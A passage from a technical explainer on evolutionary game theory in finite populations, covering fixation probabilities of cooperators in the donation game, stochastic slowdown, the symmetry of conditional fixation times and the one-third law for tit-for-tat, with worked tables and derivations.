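φ(i) = (γ^i − 1)/(γ^N − 1)

These formulas also apply to a mutant with constant fitness 1/γ among residents with fitness 1. A cooperator in the donation game therefore has the same chances as the carrier of a slightly harmful gene. With N = 100, G = 3, K = 1 and β = 0.01, γ is 1.0104, so the equivalent gene lowers fitness by about 1 percent.

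Here are the results for the same population and payoffs at three selection intensities:

| β | ρ | N·ρ | Cooperators' chance from 50 of 100 | Cooperators needed for better-than-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95% | 0.95 | 48.7% | 52 |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 0.57 | 37.4% | 63 |
| 0.1 | 0.00036% | 0.0004 | 0.6% | 94 |

N·ρ is the fixation probability as a multiple of the neutral value. At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator is a little over half as likely to take over the population as a neutral mutant, and cooperators who start as half of the population take over 37 percent of the time. Under the replicator equation, cooperators always die out, even from a starting share of 99 percent. At β = 0.1, cooperators who start as half of the population almost always die out, as the replicator equation predicts, and they must start as at least 94 of the 100 individuals to be more likely to take over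 than die out.

Population size has an effect that the shortfall alone would not suggest. At β = 0.01:

| N | Shortfall | N·ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 | 0.0004 |

A single cooperator has its largest payoff disadvantage in a population of two, the smallest possible, yet its chance of taking over there is closest to that of a neutral mutant. Cooperators take over a population of two by increasing from one to two, so selection can act against them at only one step, compared with 999 steps in a population of 1,000.

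### Where the first-order formula fails

For weak selection, the first-order formula from the previous section becomes

N·ρ ≈ 1 − [(N − 1)K + G]β/2

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) uses the same expression, which separates the two parts of the shortfall. The cost reduces N·ρ by an amount proportional to N − 1, while the help given to others reduces it by Gβ/2 at every population size. With G = 3 and K = 1, the help has the larger effect only when there are fewer than four individuals. As the population grows, the effect of the cost soon becomes much larger than that of the help.

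For N = 100, the formula is 1 − 51β. The 2004 approximation by Nowak and colleagues is a fraction, 1/(1 + 51β) in this game. The two agree to first order in β, so any gap between them shows how much the neglected higher-order terms matter.

| β | N·ρ, exact | 1 − 51β | 1/(1 + 51β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| 0.01 | 0.575 | 0.490 | 0.662 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | −4.1 | 0.164 |

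At β = 0.001, all three columns agree. At β = 0.01, where Nβ = 1, the straight line is about 15 percent too low and the fraction about 15 percent too high. The straight line is too low because it adds up the losses that selection would cause along a neutral run, but under selection fewer runs get far enough to suffer the later losses. It reaches zero at β = 1/51, or about 0.02, where the true value of N·ρ is still 0.31. The fraction never turns negative, but at β = 0.1 it is too high by a factor of 450.

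The approximation lasts longer for an even split. Traulsen and Hauert give the first-order chance for any starting number i, which is

φ(i) ≈ i/N − (i/N)(1 − i/N)[K + G/(N − 1)]Nβ/2

With 50 cooperators and β = 0.01, the linear approximation gives cooperators a fixation probability of 37.1 percent, against an exact value of 37.4. The two are close because reversing the sign of β swaps the fixation probabilities of cooperators and defectors. From an even split, the deviation from 50 percent must therefore change sign with β, which rules out a β² term and leaves an error of order β³. At β = 0.1, however, even this approximation gives a negative probability.

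### Favored, and less disfavored

As β falls toward zero, N·ρ rises toward 1 but stays below it for any β above zero. Cooperators do best at β = 0, when the game has no effect on reproduction. Weak selection therefore reduces the disadvantage of these cooperators but never favors them.

The distinction is easy to lose because "favored" has several meanings in this literature. McAvoy and colleagues separate four. The first is that a cooperator's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value, and the second is that it exceeds a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. The third and fourth are that a slight increase in β would improve the cooperator's position in the first or second comparison. Under very weak selection, the third criterion gives the same answer as the first, and the fourth the same as the second, but in general all four can give different results.

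In the donation game in a well-mixed population, the answer to all four questions is no at every selection strength β. A lone cooperator's fixation probability is 1 divided by a sum of powers of γ, and γ grows with β, so stronger selection always lowers this probability. A lone defector is γ^(N − 1) times as likely to fix as a lone cooperator. For N = 100, this factor is 1.1 at β = 0.001, 2.8 at β = 0.01 and about 27,000 at β = 0.1.

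The donation game's results agree across all values of β because the defector's lead has the same sign at every count. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2013) shows that in finite populations, results from weak selection do not in general hold under stronger selection. In games where the lead changes sign from one count to another, raising β can give more weight to some counts than to others.

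Cooney and colleagues use "favors" in yet another sense. They model assortment, in which an individual meets someone of its own type with probability q and a random member of the population otherwise. This could arise if animals mostly interact with nest-mates and rarely migrate. They say that assortment favors cooperation if raising q raises the cooperators' fixation probability relative to the defectors'. This is always true in the donation game. Their model allows an individual to meet itself, which removes the G/(N − 1) term, so a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is qG − K for any number of cooperators, and this difference increases with q.

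With N = 100, G = 3, K = 1 and β = 0.01, N·ρ is 0.58 without assortment, 0.88 at q = 1/4, 1 at q = 1/3 and 1.27 at q = 1/2. At q = 1/4, assortment helps cooperators a good deal, but selection still opposes them because N·ρ is below 1.

### What a mechanism adds

Nowak's argument in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* is that natural selection opposes cooperation unless some specific mechanism is at work. He describes five, each of which changes the payoffs that cooperators and defectors get on average, and each of which leads to a condition on G/K:

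| Mechanism | What changes | G/K must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Individuals interact with relatives | 1 / relatedness |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet again | 1 / chance of another round |
| Indirect reciprocity | Individuals know each other's reputations | 1 / chance of knowing a reputation |
| Network reciprocity | Individuals interact only with neighbors | average number of neighbors |
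| Group selection | Groups of cooperators split more often | 1 + group size / number of groups |

For kin, network and group selection, cooperators who meet the condition do better than defectors whatever the proportions of each. The conditions for the two kinds of reciprocity are weaker. They only make an established population of cooperators stable, and defectors remain stable too. Whether a lone reciprocator can take over is a harder question, covered in the section on tit-for-tat. The network rule also assumes weak selection, a large population and a particular order of events, in which a random individual dies and its neighbors compete for the empty place.

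The calculations in this section fit Nowak's claim, since no choice of G, K, N or β raises the cooperator's fixation probability to 1/N without a mechanism that supports cooperation. Traulsen and Hauert reach the same conclusion about the Prisoner's Dilemma, writing that "cooperation cannot evolve from individual selection alone".

The conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the process either. In *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Altrock and Traulsen (2009) let payoffs affect death as well as birth, so that individuals with low fitness are more likely to die. When selection is equally strong at both stages, the ratio of downward to upward steps becomes γ² instead of γ. This has the same effect on fixation as doubling β, and at β = 0.01 it reduces N·ρ from 0.57 to 0.30.

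### What drift can do

A lone cooperator's descendants can take over the population, so "cannot evolve" is too strong if it means that this never happens. At β = 0.001, the probability is 1 in 105, compared with 1 in 100 for a neutral mutant. At the mutation rate used earlier, 0.0001 per birth, the average wait for a cooperator whose descendants will take over is about 10,500 generations, only 5 percent longer than for a neutral mutant. The wait is about 17,400 generations at β = 0.01 and about 27 million at β = 0.1. The takeover itself adds little to any of these times.

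Without a mechanism that supports cooperation, drift can therefore establish it in practice only while Nβ is small. Once everyone cooperates, mutation produces defectors, and a single defector is γ^(N − 1) times as likely to take over as a single cooperator was. The population therefore eventually returns to defection. The section on recurring mutation covers how the two waiting times determine the long-run share of time spent cooperating.

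In Nowak's model of group selection, drift and competition between groups can together give a lone cooperator a better than neutral chance of taking over the population. The cooperator must first take over its own group. Selection opposes this step, which has the probability calculated here, with the group's size in place of N. The group of cooperators then competes with groups of defectors. Since cooperators earn more together, their group splits more often and tends to replace the others. With 12 groups of 10, G = 3 and K = 1, selection multiplies the neutral chance of the first step by about 1 − 6β and that of the second by about 1 + 11β. The lone cooperator's overall chance is then about (1 + 5β)/120, which is above the neutral 1/120. With only five groups, the second factor is 1 + 4β, and the overall chance is below neutral. The calculation assumes weak selection and groups that rarely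 split.

In this model, cooperators must get through an unfavorable stage by chance to reach a favorable one. A well-mixed population playing the donation game has no favorable stage, but McAvoy and colleagues found one in a star-shaped population, where one individual at the hub interacts with everyone else and the others interact only with the hub. Each cooperator pays a single cost of 1 and divides a benefit of 5 equally among its neighbors. Following the Moran order, one individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbor.

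In a star of ten individuals with one cooperator at the hub and one at the edge, the hub gets the edge cooperator's whole benefit and has a payoff of 4, while each defector gets one ninth of the hub's benefit, or 0.56. The hub then reproduces most often, and its offspring replace individuals at the edge. Reaching this state takes luck, because a lone cooperator is at a disadvantage wherever it appears. Under weak selection, the hub's advantage is too small to make up for that, and cooperators do worse than neutral mutants, as in the well-mixed case. At intermediate selection strength β, drift is strong enough to produce the favorable state occasionally, and selection is strong enough for cooperation to then spread from the hub. In a star of 2,000 individuals, the fixation probability of a cooperator peaks at nearly 140 times the neutral value. At still higher β, populations almost never get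 past the unfavorable first steps, and the fixation probability falls below neutral again.

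## One defector among cooperators: why an advantage can slow the takeover

Once everyone cooperates, cooperation lasts until a defector appears whose descendants take over. In the donation game with N = 100, G = 3, K = 1 and β = 0.01, a single defector has a 1.6 percent chance of taking over. If each birth produces a defector by mutation with probability 0.0001, a successful one appears after about 6,300 generations on average. Its descendants then take over in about 98 generations.

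Stronger selection always shortens the 6,300 generations, because it raises each defector's chance of success. In the donation game it also shortens the takeover. But in other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector can take longer than a neutral mutant to replace the cooperators, even though defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the number of each. Altrock and colleagues call this stochastic slowdown.

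### Twenty individuals

In their example, A is the defector and B the cooperator, the reverse of the donation game's labels:

| | meets a defector | meets a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Defector (A) gets | a = 0 | b = 5 |
| Cooperator (B) gets | c = −0.1 | d = 1 |

Defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, but the gain is 4 against a cooperator and only 0.1 against another defector. In a population of 20, the first defector meets only cooperators and earns 4.06 more than they do on average. When only one cooperator remains, the defectors' lead has shrunk to 0.36.

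A neutral takeover takes 380 steps, or 19 generations. With the exponential fitness rule, Altrock and colleagues find that the defector's takeover is slower than this for any β between zero and about 0.07, by at most about 4 percent. Above 0.07 the takeover is faster than neutral, and in the limit of infinitely strong selection it takes 71 steps, 81 percent fewer. A million simulated runs agree with their exact calculation.

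They then ask where the time goes, by working out how many steps a successful run spends at each count of defectors on average (the sojourn time). In a neutral run this is 20 steps at every count. The table gives exact values for the same game, with the counts in groups:

| β | Chance of takeover | Steps with 1–5 defectors | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–19 | Whole takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 380 |
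| 0.035 | 11.4% | 97 | 105 | 108 | 84 | 394 |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 75 | 85 | 103 | 86 | 349 |
| infinite | 100% | 6 | 8 | 15 | 42 | 71 |

At β = 0.035, close to the value at which takeover is slowest, selection takes 3 steps off the early stage, when defectors are few, and adds 17 later. At β = 0.1 it shortens the early stage by much more, enough to make the whole takeover faster than in a neutral population, but the last stages still take longer.

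The last cooperators are hard to remove for two reasons. Nearly all births and deaths are of defectors, so most steps change nothing. When the number of defectors does change, selection has little effect on the direction, because defectors can no longer gain much from cooperators. With one cooperator left and β = 0.1, the number of defectors changes about once in 11 steps, and only 51 percent of those changes remove the cooperator. With one defector at the start, 60 percent of changes add a second.

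This explains why selection helps little near the end. It doesn't yet explain why the takeover is slower than with no selection, since even a lead of 0.36 favors the takeover.

### A model with one favorable step

Altrock and colleagues simplify the process to a population of four to isolate the cause. The number of mutants changes by one at every step. With two or three mutants, it is equally likely to rise or fall. A lone mutant has an advantage, so the number rises from one to two with probability q = (1 + β)/2 and falls to zero with probability 1 − q.

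From two mutants, the population reaches four before falling back to one with probability 1/3, and falls back first with probability 2/3. A successful run therefore returns to one mutant zero or more times before its final climb to four. With no returns, it takes 11/3 steps on average, 1 to go from one mutant to two and 8/3 to go from two to four. Each return adds an average of 8/3 steps, 5/3 to fall back to one mutant and 1 to reach two again.

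A run that has just reached two mutants will return to one and then survive with probability 2q/3. Among successful runs, the average number of returns is therefore (2q/3)/(1 − 2q/3), and the average takeover takes

11/3 + (8/3) × (2q/3)/(1 − 2q/3)

steps.

| β | q | Chance of takeover | Returns per successful run | Steps per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 1 | 6.33 |
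| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2 | 9 |

At β = 0, half the runs that fall back to a single mutant die out at that point, so they don't count toward the average takeover time. At β = 1, all the runs that fall back survive, and the time they lost is included in the average. The advantage therefore raises the average by saving runs that were already slow, without slowing any particular run.

Selection thus changes which runs enter the average. Any advantage would do this, and most advantages speed up a takeover, but in this model the advantage helps a mutant recover from a setback without making the setback less likely. A mutant that was also favored at two and three copies would fall back to one copy less often.

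### The condition for slowdown

The same comparison works for any game. If A's payoff lead is D(i) = ui + v when i individuals play A, then for small β the next change in i is an increase with probability ½[1 + βD(i)/2] and a decrease with probability ½[1 − βD(i)/2].

Every successful run has to climb from 1 to N. Whatever else it does consists of setbacks, each of which is a step down from some count j + 1 to j and an extra step up to make good the loss. A setback multiplies the probability of the run by

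¼ × [1 + βD(j)/2] × [1 − βD(j + 1)/2] ≈ ¼ × [1 − βu/2]

A lead at j makes the recovery more likely, and an equal lead at j + 1 makes the loss less likely by the same proportion. The size of the lead therefore cancels, leaving only the difference between the two leads, −u. If u is negative, the lead shrinks as A spreads, and every setback is slightly more likely than in the neutral process. Runs with many setbacks then make up a larger share of successful runs.

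In the example, u is −0.205, so at β = 0.01 a run gains about 0.1 percent for each setback. These gains add up, because a neutral run in a population of 20 has 57 setbacks on average. A run with 100 more setbacks than another gains about 10 percent relative to it.

Shorter waits between changes partly offset the delay from the extra setbacks. As noted earlier, a constant payoff lead shortens the waits while A is in the minority and lengthens them by the same amount once A is in the majority. A shrinking lead is large when it shortens the waits and small when it lengthens them, so the waits become a little shorter overall. Relative to the neutral time, the extra setbacks add (N + 3)(N − 2)|u|β/36 and the shorter waits subtract 3(N − 2)|u|β/36. The difference is N(N − 2)|u|β/36, the first-order formula given earlier. In the example, the two parts are 2.36β and 0.31β, so the delay is 2.05β.

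So weak selection slows the takeover exactly when u is negative, that is, when b + c > a + d. A mixed pair must earn more in total than the average total of a pair of defectors and a pair of cooperators. Altrock and colleagues set a = 0 and d = 1, so their condition is b + c > 1 (one sentence of the paper misprints b + c as b − c). In their example, b + c = 4.9.

The donation game, with its constant lead and u = 0, sits exactly on the boundary, so a setback is neither more nor less probable to first order. What remains is a second-order effect. A constant lead D makes each setback less probable by a fraction of about β²D²/4, because the advantage makes a loss rarer by slightly more than it makes a recovery commoner. Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak (2006), in *A symmetry of fixation times in evolutionary dynamics*, calculated the result for a mutant with a constant fitness advantage. In the notation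 used here, the takeover time is

N(N − 1) × [1 − (N + 3)(N − 2)β²D²/72]

For the donation game at the start of this section, this is 9,753 steps, 1.5 percent below the neutral 9,900. Defectors in this game therefore never take over more slowly than a neutral mutant, but weak selection speeds them up only slightly.

The second-order effect also ends the slowdown in the other games. As β grows, a term in β² eventually exceeds a term in β, and setbacks become rarer than in a neutral run. This happens first at low counts, where the lead is largest, so the time savings in the twenty-person example start there and spread to higher counts.

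### How large the delay can get

For a given set of payoffs, the lead D hardly depends on the population size N, but u, the change in the lead from one count to the next, shrinks roughly as 1/N. The β at which the two terms balance therefore also shrinks roughly as 1/N. In a population of 200 playing the game above, β would have to be about ten times smaller for a slowdown to occur.

Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes*, had found this scaling in simpler models, in which the mutant is fitter than the residents until its numbers reach a threshold and equally fit after that. They compared populations of 20, 200 and 2,000 and found that the range of β with a slowdown and the β with the longest delay both shrink as 1/N. The longest delay, as a share of the neutral time, stays the same if the threshold is at the same fraction of the population.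 The slowdown therefore still occurs in large populations, but only under ever weaker selection, and at any fixed β it disappears once the population is large enough. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that the takeover time of a strategy that always does better grows in proportion to N ln N, far more slowly than the neutral time, N(N − 1). Four years before the effect was named, that paper's numerical examples included games in which such a strategy took over more slowly than a neutral one, but only in small populations.

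The delay can be much larger than 4 percent. In the threshold model with 20 individuals, it reaches 10 percent when the threshold is 11 and can reach 400 percent when the threshold is lower. An advantage confined to the first few mutants is the extreme case of the four-person model above, since it saves some runs from early extinction and then leaves them to drift. Ordinary two-player games have much smaller delays because their payoff lead changes linearly with the number of mutants. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) finds that games with more players per encounter can intensify the slowdown.

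Mutation can also provide the advantage. In another model in the 2010 paper, the two types are equally fit, but some offspring of B turn into A. This mutation matters most when A is rare, so it acts like an advantage that shrinks as A spreads. A lone A player's takeover is slowest when the mutation rate is close to 1/N.

The same effect occurs in organisms that carry two copies of each gene. *The effects of weak selection on neutral diversity at linked sites* describes calculations in which weakly beneficial dominant mutations take longer to spread through a population than neutral ones. So do weakly harmful recessive mutations. Both fit the condition u < 0. A dominant mutation has its full effect in a single copy, so as it spreads, more of the remaining old copies are paired with a new one and share its benefit, and its advantage shrinks. A harmful recessive mutation does no harm while it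 is rare and more harm as it becomes common, so its advantage starts at zero and becomes negative. *Allele Age Under Non-Classical Assumptions* finds a related effect, that weakly selected mutations can be about 5 percent older than neutral ones at the same frequency. Other geneticists have named this pattern "selective strolls".

A delay of this size would be hard to observe. Takeover times vary so much from run to run that one would have to average roughly 700 takeovers for a 4 percent delay to be two standard errors from the neutral value. Altrock and colleagues concede that nobody may have found the effect in a real population, and add that until recently nobody had much reason to look for it.

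The slowdown also matters little for how long cooperation lasts. At β = 0.035, the defector in the twenty-person game needs 4 percent more time to take over than a neutral mutant, but it is more than twice as likely to succeed. If defectors arise only rarely, this cuts the long wait for a successful one by more than half, while the slower takeover adds only 14 steps.

### A lone cooperator takes just as long

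Selection favors defectors over cooperators. At β = 0.1 in the same game, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators 29.5 percent of the time, while a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors 0.44 percent of the time. But a successful takeover takes 349 steps on average in either direction.

This is the symmetry mentioned earlier, and it holds for any strength of selection that allows both takeovers. Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak proved it in 2006. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives a short, independent proof that uses setbacks as above.

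Take a population of four and follow the number of A players in a run where a lone A player takes over:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

Now play the run backward from its last mixed state, and finish with a step to zero:

3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0

This is a run in which a lone B player takes over a population of A players. It also has five steps. The probability of the forward run is

T⁺(1) T⁺(2) T⁻(3) T⁺(2) T⁺(3) = [T⁺(1) T⁺(2) T⁺(3)] × [T⁺(2) T⁻(3)]

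and that of the backward run is

T⁻(3) T⁺(2) T⁻(3) T⁻(2) T⁻(1) = [T⁻(1) T⁻(2) T⁻(3)] × [T⁺(2) T⁻(3)]

The last bracket is the same in both because it belongs to the setback between 2 and 3, which consists of one step up and one step down in either direction.

The probability of any other run splits up in the same way, into a first bracket, which contains one step across each gap between neighboring counts, and a factor for the run's setbacks. Steps in which nothing changes contribute another factor, which is the same forward and backward because the population stays at the same counts in both directions. The first bracket depends only on which type wins.

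The conditional fixation time is the sum of the lengths of all successful runs, each weighted by its probability, divided by the total probability of success. The first bracket appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving an average length weighted only by the setback and idling factors. Every A run is paired with a B run that has the same length and the same factors, so the two averages are equal.

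The two types' chances of success differ only in the first bracket. In the example, it makes the lone cooperator 67 times less likely to succeed than the lone defector. But selection against cooperators makes their successful runs of every length rarer by the same factor, so the distribution of their lengths doesn't change.

Because of the pairing, successful runs of both types have the same distribution of lengths, so their variance and median agree as well as their average. Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak also prove that the two kinds of run spend the same average time at each composition of the population. A successful cooperator's run therefore has the defector's pattern in reverse. At β = 0.1, it spends longer than a neutral run while cooperators are few and makes up the time once they are many.

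The result also means that whenever a favored defector takes over more slowly than a neutral mutant, the disfavored cooperator is slower by the same amount. The two slow cases in genetics are an example, because when a new mutation is dominant and beneficial, the old variant it replaces is recessive and harmful by comparison.

### Where the symmetry fails

The proof depends on the runs starting from a single mutant. A run that starts with two A players, when reversed, ends at two A players instead of at their extinction, so it doesn't match a run in which B takes over. The times then differ, and the symmetry determines which is longer. A successful lone mutant must first become two, so the time from two onward is the full time minus the wait for the first change. In the donation game with five individuals from the first section, a lone mutant of either type takes 19.7 steps to take over.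 The lone cooperator waits 3.3 steps for its first change and the lone defector 3.0, because defecting residents are fitter than the lone cooperator and more often replace one another. Two cooperators therefore need 16.4 steps to take over and two defectors 16.7. This calculation makes the favored pair slower whenever one strategy is fitter in every mix of the two, although Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak write that the favored pair is generally faster.

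The number of mutants must also change by no more than one at a time. In Wright's model it can change by more than one, and Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak find that the two times agree there when selection is weak but differ more as selection grows stronger. The slowdown doesn't require this symmetry, however. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen also find it in Wright's model, in a simulated population of 1,000.

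In populations where individuals replace only their neighbors on a network, the state depends on where the mutants are as well as how many there are. For mutants with constant fitness, Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues show that the symmetry holds only when everyone is connected to everyone else or when the network is a ring. In both cases a neutral mutant takes over most slowly. On other networks, the mutant that takes over most slowly can have an advantage or a disadvantage. For three individuals in a line, it is 43 percent fitter than the residents. Across all networks of six individuals, its fitness ranges from 0.999 to 1.256 times that of the residents.

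A constant fitness advantage can slow a takeover on a network, but not in a well-mixed population. *Fixation times on directed graphs* (2023) shows this on a small star, where a mutant that appears at an outer node takes longer to take over as its fitness rises from 1 to about 1.023 times the residents'. The takeover time rises in this way for 182 of the 332 combinations of a four-person network and a starting position. As in the four-state model, this happens because the extra fitness turns some runs that would have ended in extinction into successful ones.

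## Tit-for-tat among unconditional defectors: the one-third law

In the Prisoner's Dilemmas of the last two sections, defectors earned more than cooperators in every mix of the two. That can change when the same two individuals play many rounds, because a cooperator can stop cooperating with a partner who defects, and the defector then profits only briefly. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Nowak and colleagues calculated how often a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population in which everyone else always defects.

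### The repeated game

In each round, two cooperators get R = 3 each and two defectors get P = 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. The gain from defecting is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whereas in the donation game it is the same against both.

Let A be tit-for-tat and B always-defect, and let each pair play n rounds. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 3n each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of n − 1. The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of n + 4. Two defectors get n each. If the number of rounds varies from pair to pair, n is the average and need not be a whole number.

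| Rounds | a | b | c | d | Invasion barrier x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 1/17 |
| n | 3n | n − 1 | n + 4 | n | 1/(2n − 3) |

Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns one point less than another defector would, however long the game lasts, because the defector can exploit it only once. Against a tit-for-tat player, it earns 2n − 4 points more than a defector would in a game of n rounds. With more than two rounds, each strategy is the best reply to itself, and the barrier to invasion by tit-for-tat falls as the number of rounds increases.

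In an infinite population, tit-for-tat spreads only if it starts above the barrier, which a lone player can't do. In a population of 100 with ten rounds, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9, while the defectors earn 10.04 on average. Tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors only when there are at least eight of them. A barrier of 1/17 would suggest six, but nobody plays against themselves, so each tit-for-tat player has one fewer cooperative partner. Tit-for-tat therefore has to grow from one player to eight by chance before selection favors it.

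### The condition on payoffs and population size

For weak selection, the first-order formula for the fixation probability, multiplied by N, is

N·ρ ≈ 1 + (N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]β/6

where ui + v is A's payoff minus B's when i individuals play A. A lone A player has a better chance than a neutral mutant if the square bracket is positive. Writing out u and v and multiplying by N − 1 gives

(N + 1)(a − b − c + d) + 3N(b − d) − 3(a − d) > 0

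and collecting the terms that belong to each payoff gives the condition of Nowak and colleagues:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

With two individuals, a and d drop out and b must exceed c, since the only possible meeting is between an A player and a B player. In a large population, only the terms with N matter, and the condition becomes

a + 2b > c + 2d

In a large population under weak selection, strategy A's fixation probability exceeds 1/N when a − c > 2(d − b), meaning that A's payoff advantage over B against A players is more than twice its disadvantage against B players. Since A's invasion barrier is x* = (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)], this condition holds exactly when x* < 1/3. This result is called the one-third law.

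For tit-for-tat, the condition for any N simplifies to

(2n − 6)N > 4n + 3

With ten rounds, N must exceed 43/14, or about 3.1, so four individuals are enough. With four rounds, N must exceed 9.5. With three rounds, the barrier is exactly one third and the left side is zero, so no population is large enough. Conversely, a population of three needs more than 10.5 rounds, a population of four needs more than 6.75, and the requirement falls toward 3 as the population grows. In a population of two, tit-for-tat never has a better chance of fixation than a neutral mutant, because it gets n − 1 while its only competitor gets n + 4.

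The condition also says something about stronger selection. Nowak and colleagues state that if weak selection opposes A replacing B, then stronger selection opposes it too. Under the exponential fitness rule, the proof is short. Let L(k) be the sum of A's payoff leads over B at the counts 1 to k, with L(0) = 0. The exact formula for the fixation probability then becomes

1/ρ = Σ exp(−β·L(k))

where k runs from 0 to N − 1. The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average exponent. So if the average of L(k) is zero or negative, the N terms add up to at least N, and ρ is at most 1/N at every β. The average of L(k) is positive exactly when the weak-selection condition holds.

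Meeting the condition is therefore necessary at any strength of selection, but it guarantees a better-than-neutral chance of fixation only if selection is weak enough. A population of ten playing four rounds just meets it, since the threshold is 9.5. At β = 0.1, the first-order formula gives N·ρ = 1.02, but the exact value is 0.98.

### Where one third comes from

The law involves a share of one third, although nothing in the model singles out that number. Most invasion attempts fail, and in *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics*, Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) set out to explain the share by asking whom the players meet during a typical attempt.

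The derivation starts with one neutral mutant and includes only the steps that change the number of A players, since payoffs make no difference when a defector replaces a defector. A neutral run spends an average of N/i steps with i A players, and a fraction 2i(N − i)/N² of those steps change the number. The population therefore leaves count i an average of 2(N − i)/N times. For N = 100, that is 1.98 times for i = 1, once for i = 50 and 0.02 times for i = 99. Most runs end early, so the population seldom reaches the high counts.

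In terms of the share x of A players, the weight of each share is 2(1 − x), a straight line that falls from 2 to 0. The mean share under this weight is

∫ x · 2(1 − x) dx = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

with x running from 0 to 1. A's payoff lead over B is also a straight line in x, and the average of a straight line is its value at the average point. Averaged over an invasion attempt, A therefore earns more than B if it earns more when one third of the population plays A, which is the case when the barrier is below one third.

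Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the law by how often players meet each type. In the steps that change the number of A players, both types meet B players twice as often as A players on average, so an A player earns an average of (a + 2b)/3 and a B player (c + 2d)/3. With ten rounds, tit-for-tat earns 16 and defectors earn 11.3. With four rounds they earn 6 and 5.3, and with three rounds both earn 4.3. To first order, weak selection doesn't change how often the population has each number of A players, so the averages from the neutral process are good enough.

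For large N, the size of the effect follows from the same two averages:

N·ρ ≈ 1 + (Nβ/2) × [(a + 2b)/3 − (c + 2d)/3]

With ten rounds, N = 100 and β = 0.001, this gives 1.23, and the exact value is 1.22.

Ohtsuki and colleagues show that the argument also reproduces the full condition exactly for small populations. The average count is then (N + 1)/3, slightly more than a third of the population. With four rounds and ten individuals, this count is 3.67, at which tit-for-tat would earn 5.67 and defectors 5.63. With nine individuals, it is 3.33, at which tit-for-tat would earn 5.63 and defectors 5.67. The minimum population size therefore lies between nine and ten.

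Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2018), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, give another proof of the law by tracing family trees backward. Suppose that all A players in a large population descend from one mutant, and pick three individuals at random: an A player, a B player it might replace, and the A player's partner in the game. Now trace their lines back to when the mutant appeared. The partner plays A only if its line has merged with the A player's by then. The A player's and B player's lines can't have merged, so the partner's line has merged with the A player's, the B player's or neither. For a neutral mutant, averaged over the whole run, these three cases are equally common, so the partner plays A one third of the time.

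Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that the one-third law is useful in experiments. Measuring a fixation probability directly takes on the order of N repeated invasions, where N is the population size, and this is rarely feasible. An experimenter could instead mix one third A and two thirds B in a large population and see which type grows faster. If growth doesn't vary linearly with A's share, the experimenter could measure A's growth rate at many shares and check whether the average is positive.

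### Too small, too large

Nowak and colleagues found that the ratio of tit-for-tat's fixation probability to the neutral value, N·ρ, first rises and then falls as the population grows.

The table gives exact values for β = 0.1 under the exponential rule.

| N | N·ρ, ten rounds | ρ, ten rounds | N·ρ, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 38% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 19% | 0.98 |
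| 20 | 2.69 | 13% | 1.14 |
| 50 | 3.80 | 7.6% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.39 | 4.4% | 0.98 |
| 200 | 4.31 | 2.2% | 0.49 |
| 500 | 2.59 | 0.52% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.08% | 0.0004 |

With ten rounds, N·ρ peaks at about 4.5 in a population of about 140, and tit-for-tat is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant in populations from four to a little over 900. With four rounds, the peak is only about 1.2, and tit-for-tat has this advantage only in populations from about a dozen to just under 100.

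In very small populations, tit-for-tat suffers from the effect described earlier for the donation game. Its first-round cooperation gives a defector 5 points, and when there are few other players, each defector it helps is a large share of its competition.

The decline in large populations comes from the barrier. With ten rounds, tit-for-tat players do worse than defectors until they make up about 6 percent of the population, which is seven players in a population of 100 and about 60 in a population of 1,000. Tit-for-tat starts with one player and has to spread to that number against selection.

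In the population of 100, tit-for-tat starting from one player has a 9.7 percent chance of ever reaching eight players, compared with 12.5 percent for a neutral mutant, because selection works against it while it is rare. Once it has eight players, it takes over 45 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a neutral type, so its overall chance of taking over is higher than a neutral mutant's. In the population of 1,000, its chance of reaching 60 players is only 0.16 percent, about a tenth of the neutral 1.7 percent. From there it takes over about half the time, but its overall chance of taking over is still lower than a neutral mutant's.

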